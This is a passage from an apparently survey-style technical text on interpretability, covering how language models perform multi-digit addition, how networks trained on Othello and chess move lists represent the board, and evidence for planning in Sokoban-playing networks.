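A larger circle, with T = 100, gives the last two digits of a sum. The angles for 57 and 48 are 205.2° and 172.8°, which add up to 378°, or 18° after a full turn. This is the angle for 5, so the last two digits are 05. The tens digit is correct even though no step has computed a carry. However, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, compared with 36° on the smaller one, so they are harder to tell apart. A network could make up for this by using the larger circle for a rough value and the smaller one for the last digit.

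Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of labour in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Baeumel and colleagues summarise it, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer and another finds its last digit. For example, if the estimate for 57 + 48 is 102 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 105, the nearest number to 102 that ends in 5. This always gives the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart.

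Both methods are procedures, though not column addition, and neither needs a carry. A linear probe could still decode a carry from the units digits and the last digit of the answer.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes the evidence from Claude as suggestive but not definitive. The case for both methods is strongest where they explain something that a list of heuristics does not. Angles, for example, explain how a large number of units could respond to remainders without each one separately learning which pairs of numbers produce them.

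### A separate group of units for each digit

Baeumel and colleagues looked for MLP units that specialise in one column of a sum. They recorded activations on 1,000 three-digit sums without carries and selected the units whose activations differed most reliably between digit pairs in that column, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3. They then replaced the activations of one column's units with those from a run on another sum. For example, if the ones-column units in a run on 347 + 231 = 578 are given their activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should change to 573.

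The table gives the share of additions in which the model's top answer changed exactly as intended. Each figure is for the best of the seven cutoffs the researchers tried for selecting units.

| Model | Units digit (%) | Tens digit (%) | Hundreds digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

These models treat a three-digit number as one token, so the input format doesn't force them to handle the digits separately. Damage to the activations would rarely produce an answer with one digit from the other sum and two from the original, so the results are good evidence that the groups of MLP units have some control over individual digits. But the interventions failed to make the intended change in most cases for Llama3-70B and in about half for the other two models. The groups are also large, and on average about 60%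 of the MLP units per layer in Llama3-8B belonged to one of them.

Baeumel and colleagues then tested swaps that should create a carry. They copied the ones-column units from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if those units also passed on a carry, and 572 if they didn't. Across 200 pairs, the answers without the carry gained much more probability than the answers with it. The researchers suggest that the network handles carries separately. For instance, the tens units might get the carry directly from the digits of the original sum, which the swap wouldn't change.

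The same experiment can test whether the model combines rough size and last digit by choosing the nearest number with that digit. After the swap, the last digit is 2 but the rough size should still be about 578, which is closer to 582 than to 572. In other pairs, the answer without the carry is closer. If all suitable digits are equally common, the nearest answer includes the carry in 42% of pairs and omits it in 42%, with ties in the rest. This method should therefore produce the two kinds of answer about equally often, but Llama3-8B did not. The result counts against the method in Llama3-8B, but not necessarily in Claude. The swap may also have changed part of the size estimate, because the groups contain so many units.

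Baeumel and colleagues propose that the heuristics may be fragments of these digit groups. Among the most selective units in each group, they found a unit in the ones-column group that responds to even answers and a unit in the hundreds-column group that responds to answers from 900 to 999, which are the answers with a hundreds digit of 9.

They describe this as a small exploratory analysis, and not every heuristic fits. The range from 150 to 180 covers several tens digits and includes only one number from the 180s. The problems used to select the groups also had no carries, so the hundreds digit of the answer always equalled the sum of the hundreds digits. Testing the units on 457 + 448 = 905 would separate these two quantities, because the hundreds digits add up to 8. A unit that responds to answers in the 900s should become active, but one that responds to hundreds digits adding up to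 9 should not.

Models that write one digit at a time may do less of the addition at once. In Gemma 2 9B, just before it wrote the hundreds digit, the researchers found many units for the hundreds column, fewer for the tens and none for the ones. Citing earlier work, they suggest that such a model computes the digit it is about to write and the next one to its right, in case that column carries.

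### The carry potential

Wen and colleagues developed a more detailed account of carries by studying how Qwen3-4B, which also writes one digit at a time, adds three ten-digit numbers. They define the carry potential at a column as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The whole-number part of Φ is the carry. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11. The potential is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds digit of the answer is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, as it should be in 651.

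Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds down. It should then make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. If δ is the fractional part of Φ and σ is the standard deviation of the error, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term covers carries that are too low, and the second covers carries that are too high.

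The best fit to the model's mistakes had σ = 0.05. With this value, a potential of 1.51 almost never gives the wrong carry, but a potential of 1.05 gives it 16% of the time and 1.01 gives it 42% of the time. The curve accounted for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one mistakes. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and a partly trained version of one of Quirke and colleagues' small addition networks showed the same pattern. For Qwen3-4B, σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and 0.25 with five.

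This is a success for the account, since mistakes could have followed many other patterns. But a short calculation suggests the error may not be random. Suppose a model uses only r₁ and substitutes an average for the contribution of the columns beyond it. For three numbers with random digits, the true contribution of those columns has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the fitted σ. Many mistakes could therefore come from using only the next column, as Gemma 2 9B seems to do. This wouldn't explain the results for four and five numbers, where the same calculation gives a standard deviation of only about 0.06.

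Comparing sums with the same potential but different columns could distinguish the two explanations. If the next two columns add up to 9 and 5 in one sum and to 8 and 15 in another, and the rest are 0, the potential is 0.95 in both and no carry reaches the current column. If the errors are random, the model should be wrong equally often on both sums. A model that looks one column ahead would estimate 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 for the first and wrongly add a carry, but would estimate 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95 for the second and correctly add none.

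The evidence that the model represents Φ internally is weaker. When Wen and colleagues plotted last-layer activations, sums with the same column total lay roughly in order of carry potential. But Φ is a weighted sum of the column sums, which are sums of digits. A linear probe can therefore compute it from any activations in which the digits' values are readable, as with the threshold calculation for ordinary carries.

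With random digits, r₁ alone accounts for 99% of the variation in Φ, so a probe doesn't need all the digits. The smooth ordering of the activations could therefore come almost entirely from the neighbouring column. A more informative test would probe for the remaining part, Φ − r₁/10, and compare the result with that of the same probe on the raw digits.

Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry. They averaged the last-layer activations for sums where the model correctly wrote 4 after a carry of 1 and, separately, for sums with the same column total where it correctly wrote 5 after a carry of 2. Shifting activations from one average towards the other changed the digit, and smaller shifts were enough in cases close to a threshold. However, the two averages also differed in the digit the model was about to write, so shifting last-layer activations towards the average for 5 should make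 the model more likely to write 5 whether or not it uses a carry potential.

### Finding the right digit when the model writes the wrong one

Logistic regression probes could decode several variables from the same last-layer activation in Qwen3-4B, just before it wrote the fifth digit.

| Decoded variable | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8 |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6 |
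| Incoming carry | 96.8 |
| Correct digit | 94.9 |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4 |

The result for the column sum shows that the network has done more than copy the digits, because a linear probe given the digits separately could reach at most 75% if all digits were equally common, by the same argument as for two numbers. But the last layer has to represent the answer digit, and subtracting the carry from it gives the last digit of the column sum. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network computed the last digit of the column sum before the answer digit.

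The probes for the model's digit and the correct digit can both do well because the two digits are usually the same. When they differ, the model's digit is typically off by one, and the activation lies near the boundary between the two digits. A probe that places this boundary slightly differently from the model's output step can recover the correct digit in some of these cases.

When the model gets a digit wrong, the correct one can be decoded less often than the overall accuracy of 94.9% suggests. Wen and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe to predict the correct digit and replaced the model's digits with the probe's predictions. This corrected only 32% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged, raising accuracy from 86.3% to 89.1%.

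Wen and colleagues also combined a probe for the column sum with one for the carry potential. If no carry within 0.1 of the decoded potential could explain the model's digit, they replaced it with the digit the probes implied. This corrected 30% of the mistakes and raised accuracy to 89.6%. They take this as evidence that the model retains the right components when it writes the wrong digit. But the probes might be doing part of the addition that the model got wrong, since both had hidden layers and could combine digits in ways a linear probe can't.

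The probes could hardly decode the column sum or the answer digit before layer 24, where accuracy jumped, and the sharpest gains came in the attention outputs. The probes were therefore not simply reading digits that had been available at that position from the start. Attention may have brought in digits, partly combined results, or both.

### Carries before and after post-training

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares probes at two stages in the training of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning on example answers and after later training that included rewards for answers that a program could check. The probes decoded incoming and outgoing carries from the model's activations while it worked through additions in writing. Their accuracy was similar at both stages and varied little from layer to layer.

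The later training may have taught the model to compute carries without making them easier to decode, because a probe that adds the digits itself would do equally well at both stages. The published curves compare the probes with uniform guessing, which doesn't test whether the probes are adding the digits themselves.

Attempts to change the carry mostly failed. Each experiment used a pair of sums in which replacing the incoming carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 test pairs for the earlier model and 8 of 64 for the final one. Copying whole activations at a single layer from the eight tokens before the relevant step did not produce it in any pair.

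These failures are hard to interpret because the model was writing out its working. An earlier line might have stated the carry, so the model could have reread it after the swap. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also gave little evidence of a usable carry, even though its models answered directly, so written working can't be the only difficulty. According to the paper on post-training, no earlier study of ordinary pretrained models had found a representation that changes an answer digit, updates the resulting carry correctly and leaves the rest of the calculation intact.

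### One mechanism or several

Some of these accounts could describe the same units at different levels of detail. Nikankin and colleagues' term "heuristic" describes what a single unit does, while the other accounts describe how units work together. A unit that responds to answers ending in 8 is a heuristic, or partial rule, in their terms. It could also belong to the ones-column group, respond to one position on the ten-number circle, or form part of a pathway for the last digit. Many units that each respond to a range of answers could together provide a rough estimate of size.

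The accounts conflict over whether the network first computes a value for the sum that later units share. If heuristics are independent, each unit computes its own pattern from the two numbers. In the Clock method, the network computes an angle for the sum, and later units can all use it. To test this, a researcher could replace the encoded angle of the sum partway through the network without changing the encodings of the original numbers. If the later units that respond to the last digit use the shared angle, their responses should change to match the new one, but if they work independently from the original numbers, their responses should stay the same.

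The accounts also differ on how the tens digit comes to include the carry. If the model uses angles on a large circle, or combines a rough estimate with the last digit, the carry is included automatically. If it computes each column separately, it needs some signal from the columns to the right, and the carry potential has been proposed as that signal. Baeumel and colleagues' swaps suggest that the signal doesn't come from the units that control the last digit, but they don't show where it does come from.

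Wen and colleagues see another conflict in the mistakes models make. On a circle of ten digits, 9 is next to 0, so a model should slip from 9 to 0 as easily as from 4 to 5. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the digits lie roughly in a line, with 0 and 9 far apart, and Wen and colleagues argue that this makes slips from 9 to 0 less likely. But the last layer mainly prepares the output, and a network could add angles in earlier layers and then convert the result to this line.

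Models may add in different ways. Llama3-8B needs all the digits of a short answer at once, while Qwen3-4B needs only the next digit and the carry into it. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for models that read and write numbers one digit at a time.

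## Board states in networks trained on game moves

In board games, the position of the pieces is a clearer intermediate variable than those in a large language model's addition. A person given only a list of moves has to work out where the pieces are before choosing a legal move. Networks trained on such lists never see a board, so researchers can test whether the networks work out the positions and whether they use them.

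### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All trapped discs then change colour. The natural procedure keeps a board and updates it after each move,

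board after move t = update(board after move t − 1, move t),

then checks which empty squares allow a capture.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the researchers did not give the network the layout of the board. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that opened on one of the four possible first squares, the error rate was 0.02%. This result rules out a lookup table of whole games, but the network could still be using a set of heuristics.

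The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table shows the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Probe | Random weights (%) | Trained on random games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe did best after the seventh layer, where its error was 26.2% when the network had random weights. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board. The comparison with random weights doesn't rule this out, because training may only have made the moves easier for the probe to read.

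Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to change the board state that the probe decoded. To turn a white disc black, they changed the activations in small steps, following the gradient of the probe's error, until the probe classified that square as black. They did this at the last position in each of the last five layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour, so a single edit might have had little effect.

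If the edited board had N legal moves, the researchers compared them with the network's top N moves, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each wrong move counts twice, once as an illegal move and once for the legal move it displaced, so at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

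The edits worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The network can't have learned which moves usually follow those boards, so it must be combining information about separate squares. This is good evidence that it uses something close to the board the probe reads.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe can decode the board from Othello-GPT if each disc is labelled "mine" when it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" when it belongs to the opponent. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0%. The failure of linear probes with the black and white labels had earlier suggested that Othello-GPT stores the board nonlinearly.

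The difference arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × p is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe that reads m and p separately can't multiply them, for the same reason that it can't compute (a + b) mod 10 from two separate digits. It can still recognise empty squares, which make up 53% of the total. If it guesses the colour of the others, it will be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time overall, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

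The nonlinear probe could do the multiplication, so it computed part of what it decoded, but only the conversion of "mine" into "black". The network had already tracked the captures. Garg's simple features, which ignore captures, classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with only 81% accuracy.

The new labels also made the board easier to edit. For each square, Nanda and colleagues took the probe's direction for the desired state, v, and added a multiple of it to the activation at each layer:

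h′ = h + α·v,

where α sets the size of the change. This worked at least as well as the gradient method:

| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with gradient steps | Errors with added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a direction to the network's activations could change its moves through a dormant pathway. This is less likely here than with distributed alignment search, because the researchers trained the probe to read the state of the board's squares rather than to find directions that change the moves.

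The relative labels "mine" and "yours" suit the game because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own. In other domains, the right variable may be harder to guess. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku organises its representation around the groups of cells that the rules constrain, rather than single cells. Nanda and colleagues warn that which variables seem natural may depend on the observer. A linear probe's success would also be weaker evidence if researchers had tried many labels to get it, so the edits are important evidence that the network itself uses "mine" and "yours" as variables.

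### When the network uses the board

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, tested which layers of Othello networks use the board by editing activations one layer at a time. They took games with two possible next moves, ran the network after one of them, and changed the activations to match the board that the other move would have produced. If the network uses the board at the edited layer, its predictions should then resemble those it makes after the other move.

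In an eight-layer network, edits to the encoded board state worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, even though the probe was about 99.5% accurate there. A probe could also decode most of the board from one-layer networks, but editing the board state in those networks did not have the expected effect. The smallest of them still produced legal moves about 95% of the time.

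The one-layer result makes sense because only the output step comes after the edited layer. That step computes one weighted sum for each move, but whether a move is legal depends on a combination of discs, such as an opposing disc with one's own disc beyond it. Once its representation of the board is complete, the network has no layer left to check for such combinations.

Even the eight-layer network may not always need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required the probe to read correctly only the squares that made each move legal.

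Editing the network's internal board state changed its predictions correctly even after move 30, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Simpler rules may be enough to predict legal moves this late in the game, because few squares are empty and more of them are legal. The researchers suggest that the network has several ways to find legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it using the board.

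### One capture by two methods

Editing the board state shows that the network uses it, but not how the network computes it. Othello-GPT, which has eight layers, can't compute it by updating a finished board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that doing so for a whole game would take a transformer about 60 layers, because a board finished at one move is available at the next move only one layer later.

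The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one unit in the second layer that helps update the board by a much simpler rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, the unit pushes the network towards reading B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs.

Suppose that Black has just played A4. The game's rule requires looking along the line from A4 until it reaches a black disc or an empty square. The unit doesn't check the colours:

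| Line before the move | Game's rule for this line | Unit's rule |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 white, D4 black | B4 and C4 turn black | Mark B4, C4 and D4 as black |
| B4, C4 and D4 white, E4 empty | Nothing changes | Mark B4, C4 and D4 as black |
| B4 empty | Nothing changes | Do nothing |

In the first case, both methods give the right board. In the second, A4 must have captured discs along another line, and the unit is wrong. The unit made this mistake in seven of 50 games. Later layers corrected it every time, though the network took longer to reach the right colours. In another six games, B4 or C4 was empty, and the unit stayed inactive.

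The case study traces how the unit's activation depends on B4. Three attention heads in the first layer carry information about whether anyone has played there, and another unit suppresses the rule if nobody has. In the game where the investigation began, the rule explained only 20% to 25% of the change in how the network represented C4. The case study suggests that the network computes the board state using many such rules, but it examines only one in detail.

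### Copying colours and flipping discs

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) proposes a more general mechanism for part of the board-state computation. Most attention heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's. According to Maar, they copy each square's colour from earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. The copied colours can correct an earlier layer's mistakes. In one example, the first layer represented a disc as white although it had turned black three moves earlier, and attention then corrected the colour.

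To test this, Maar kept only a few directions in the activations, mainly those representing which player's disc was on a square and whether it had just flipped. For filled squares, attention using only these directions gave the same colour as the full network 81.8% of the time. Copying colours this way resembles the game's rule that every disc keeps its colour until a capture changes it.

Maar then looked for MLP units that identified the captures. Each candidate rule specified a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end of the line. For each move, Maar kept the units that matched the applicable rules and replaced the other units' outputs with averages. The network identified flipped discs no better than when all units' outputs were replaced, except in later layers, where many units were kept.

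Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that single units follow interpretable rules, and warns that the code may contain a bug. The experiment tested exact capture rules, but the A4 unit follows a looser rule that works only together with later corrections. The experiment's failure is therefore stronger evidence against a neat set of capture detectors than against a large set of approximate rules.

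### Units that recognise legal moves

The evidence for rules is better in the second half of the task, finding legal moves from the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, extended 2024 research that had found units that respond to particular patterns of discs that make a move legal. For each unit, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs that move flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 units.

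To test whether these units mattered, the researchers chose two patterns that could each make a move to a square legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They disabled the units for one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in the first group and 0.031 in the second, across 60 squares. It fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases in the first group and 1.5% in the second.

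The units contribute to the patterns they match, but other parts of the network can usually make up for their loss. The paper's abstract describes the damage as 5 to 10 times greater for the matching pattern, but the average fall in probability was only about twice as large.

A set of local rules can carry out this step exactly. An 8-by-8 board has 960 combinations of a playable square, a direction and a number of discs to capture in that direction, or about 16 per playable square on average. A move is legal if at least one of the combinations for its square is present. Each layer of the network has 2,048 units, enough for one per combination.

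Such a network would resemble a hardware adder in that it would reuse the same units across games but use different units for different squares. Since the edits show that the board lies between the moves and the answer, Othello-GPT seems to follow, in outline, a procedure of constructing a board and using it to find legal moves, at least for much of the game. However, it seems to construct the board by accumulating approximate updates.

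Singh and colleagues also checked for a second copy of the board. They deleted the probe's directions for each square after the sixth layer and fitted a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. They take this as confirmation that the representation is unique. But 33% is chance level only if the three states are weighted equally; otherwise, always answering "empty" would score higher. It is also surprisingly low, because neighbouring squares should give some clue to the missing one. A nonlinear copy could still have survived the deletion.

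### Seven families of language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

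Instead of probing for the board, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another. If F₁ and F₂ are the final-layer activations of two models on the same games, they looked for the matrix W that minimises

‖W F₁ − F₂‖,

and measured how similar the activations were after this transformation. They also learned such maps without telling the method which activations belonged together. They report high similarity between models and up to 99% accuracy without paired examples, and consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

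The comparison shows that different architectures learn similar structure, so the original finding is unlikely to be peculiar to one network. It is weaker evidence that this structure represents the board. All the models learn to predict the same legal moves, so their final layers must represent those moves, however they compute them. Networks that shared a set of heuristics could align equally well. Comparing positions that have the same legal moves but different boards would help to show whether the networks share a representation of the board or only of the legal moves.

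### Chess

Chess is a harder test because it has six types of piece. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) fitted linear probes that classified each square into one of 13 states: empty, or one of the six piece types in either colour. As in Othello, the choice of labels mattered. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes worked when pieces were labelled as the player's own or the opponent's, but not when they were labelled white or black.

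Many chess pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game, so a probe could score well by memorizing the opening position. The same paper tested for this by excluding empty squares and pieces that had not moved. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed pieces and false detections, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) also cites chess experiments by Mei and colleagues in which editing the decoded pieces shifted move probabilities in the expected direction.

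Researchers can use a network's predicted moves, rather than a probe, to test some of its information about the board. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) uses a notation in which each move is a starting square followed by a destination. If the network receives a game and then the starting square f1, where a bishop stands, its next token is a predicted destination for the bishop. Predicting g1 would suggest that the network hasn't identified the piece as a bishop, since bishops can't move sideways. Predicting g2 when a pawn of the same colour is there would suggest that it doesn't correctly represent the pawn's position.

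### Testing more than the next move

A high rate of legal moves can be misleading, because a model can achieve it without keeping any record of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a simplified Connect-4, where players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always chooses a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

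Vafa and colleagues propose two tests based on longer continuations. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The second checks whether, after sequences that lead to different states, it recognises continuations that are legal after one but not the other. In Othello, these tests show whether the network responds only to the board or also to the order of the moves that produced it.

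Vafa and colleagues studied transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models chose a valid turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe appeared to recover the current location in the journey. But the street map implied by the routes they generated contained impossible streets, and the models no longer navigated reliably when the researchers introduced detours. The researchers report that Othello models can also do well on the usual tests even when what they have learned is far from the true rules. A network might therefore represent the board accurately in ordinary games but unreliably in unusual ones.

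In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such failures in 24 chess networks. Their program played only legal moves as White and tried to make the network reply with an illegal one. The table gives results for two networks trained to predict the next token in random games.

| How White chose its moves | Games with an illegal reply, 500,000 training games (%) | Games with an illegal reply, 10 million training games (%) |
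|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.4 | 67.3 |
| Network's own preferred legal move | 41.9 | 17.2 |
| Move most likely to cause an illegal reply | 99.6 | 97.2 |
| Move that made the board probe most inaccurate | 88.6 | 54.1 |

All 24 networks sometimes made illegal moves. These figures are per game, so they look worse than the error rate per move. A network that makes an illegal move 1.5% of the time would make at least one in about 68% of games in which it moves 75 times.

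Random play by White differs from the good games some networks were trained on, but those networks did not necessarily fail more often against it. One trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 10.7% of games against random play. It may have won many of those games before making an illegal move, so the low rate doesn't show that it tracks unusual positions better.

The last row of the table shows whether the decoded board predicts the network's behaviour. If the network chose its moves from that board, a strategy that makes the board less accurate should cause more illegal replies than random play. In all 12 networks trained on random games, it caused fewer. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their networks.

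The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because their probes read the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits to the last two layers of an Othello network had no apparent effect, even though the network used the board in earlier layers. The probes' errors may also have involved pieces that didn't affect the network's reply. Editing the decoded chess board in the middle layers of the same networks would be a more direct test.

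## Plans and search frontiers

A network that plans must work out what would happen next, and perhaps compare several possibilities before it acts, whereas a network that tracks an Othello board only has to work out what has already happened. Researchers have decoded future moves from networks that play Sokoban and chess, and sets of reachable nodes from networks that search for paths through graphs. Planning variables are harder to identify in advance than board states, because the rules of a game determine the board but not how a player should choose a move.

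### What a search keeps track of

A search keeps track of the candidates it has reached and of the frontier, the candidates it will expand next. It also needs a way to evaluate candidates and choose between them. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest kinds, examines everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on.

Suppose that a graph has five nodes, S, A, B, C and D, with one-way edges from S to A, S to B, A to C, B to C and B to D. A breadth-first search for a route from S to D holds the following:

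| Steps taken | Reached | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S |
| 1 | S, A, B | A, B |
| 2 | S, A, B, C, D | C, D |

The only evaluation is a check for whether the search has reached D. It then chooses the route S, B, D.

That route is a plan. A network that encodes it may have found it by searching, memorized it, or followed a rule that happens to work here, such as "go to the node with the most outgoing edges". Decoding a plan may therefore reveal only the result of the process, as with the probe for valid maze routes in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

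Decoding A after one step and C after two would be better evidence of a search. Neither node is on the route, so a network that had only memorized the route would not need to represent them. The probe still needs to be compared with a baseline probe trained on the raw input, because the list of edges already shows which nodes S leads to.

### Decoding plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned by trial and error to play on 8-by-8 grids with four boxes. The network has no separate component for predicting the effects of moves. Its three recurrent layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Each layer keeps 32 numbers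 for every square.

The researchers fitted linear probes at each square for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either variable could also be "never". The labels came from the network's later actions.

Each probe read only the network's 32 numbers for one square, but it did far better than a probe that read the square's raw contents. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-input probe a good deal but barely helped the network's probes. The network had evidently brought information to each square from elsewhere on the board, which a probe reading only that square couldn't do itself.

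Bush and colleagues then made the network wait for five moves at the start of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans became more accurate over these ticks, and they conclude that the network was refining its plans. They measured accuracy by comparing the decoded plans with what the network later did, so accuracy would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan. But the network also solved more levels when it had the extra ticks, and this benefit emerged during training as the plans became easier to decode.

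The strongest signs of a search came from watching the decoded plans form. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network replaced an obstructed route with a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both ends until the two parts meet. These observations are evidence about the process rather than the outcome, but they come from selected examples.

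To test whether the network used its plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random directions of similar size instead.

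| Edit | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The edits specified only the start of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest, as one would expect if it extends partial plans. However, a network that selected one move at a time might also take the long route once the edit had made it less likely to take the short one.

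### A plan without a search

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish plans from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They found good evidence that a similar network has a plan, but little evidence that it searches.

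Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They tested it on difficult levels from a standard collection, where a greedy player would fail. When they edited the activations so that the probe read a new direction for a box, the box moved as intended in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. In many of the failures, the intended push would have trapped the box, and the network did not make it.

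Edits to the player's direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% when any alternative counted as a success, whereas Bush and colleagues had succeeded in up to 98.8% of levels. The difference probably comes from the levels. In Bush and colleagues' handmade levels, the player only had to walk to another part of the grid by one of two routes. On difficult levels, the next box to push mostly determines where the player walks, so the plan for the boxes can override an edit to the plan for the player.

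The same network sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its decoded plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved about 60% faster per step while it walked. When the researchers forced the network to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The circles apparently give the network more time to compute, which it would need both for a search and for gradually refining one plan.

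Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They could not find a representation of how good each plan was, or several plans held at once. The waiting time a level needed also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. These reasons are rather weak, because the network may represent the value of a plan in a form the probe couldn't detect, and A* is only one way to search.

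### Reading the plan from the network's channels

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found that in some, a high value means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. They classed 59 of the 96 as path channels, which hold these moves.

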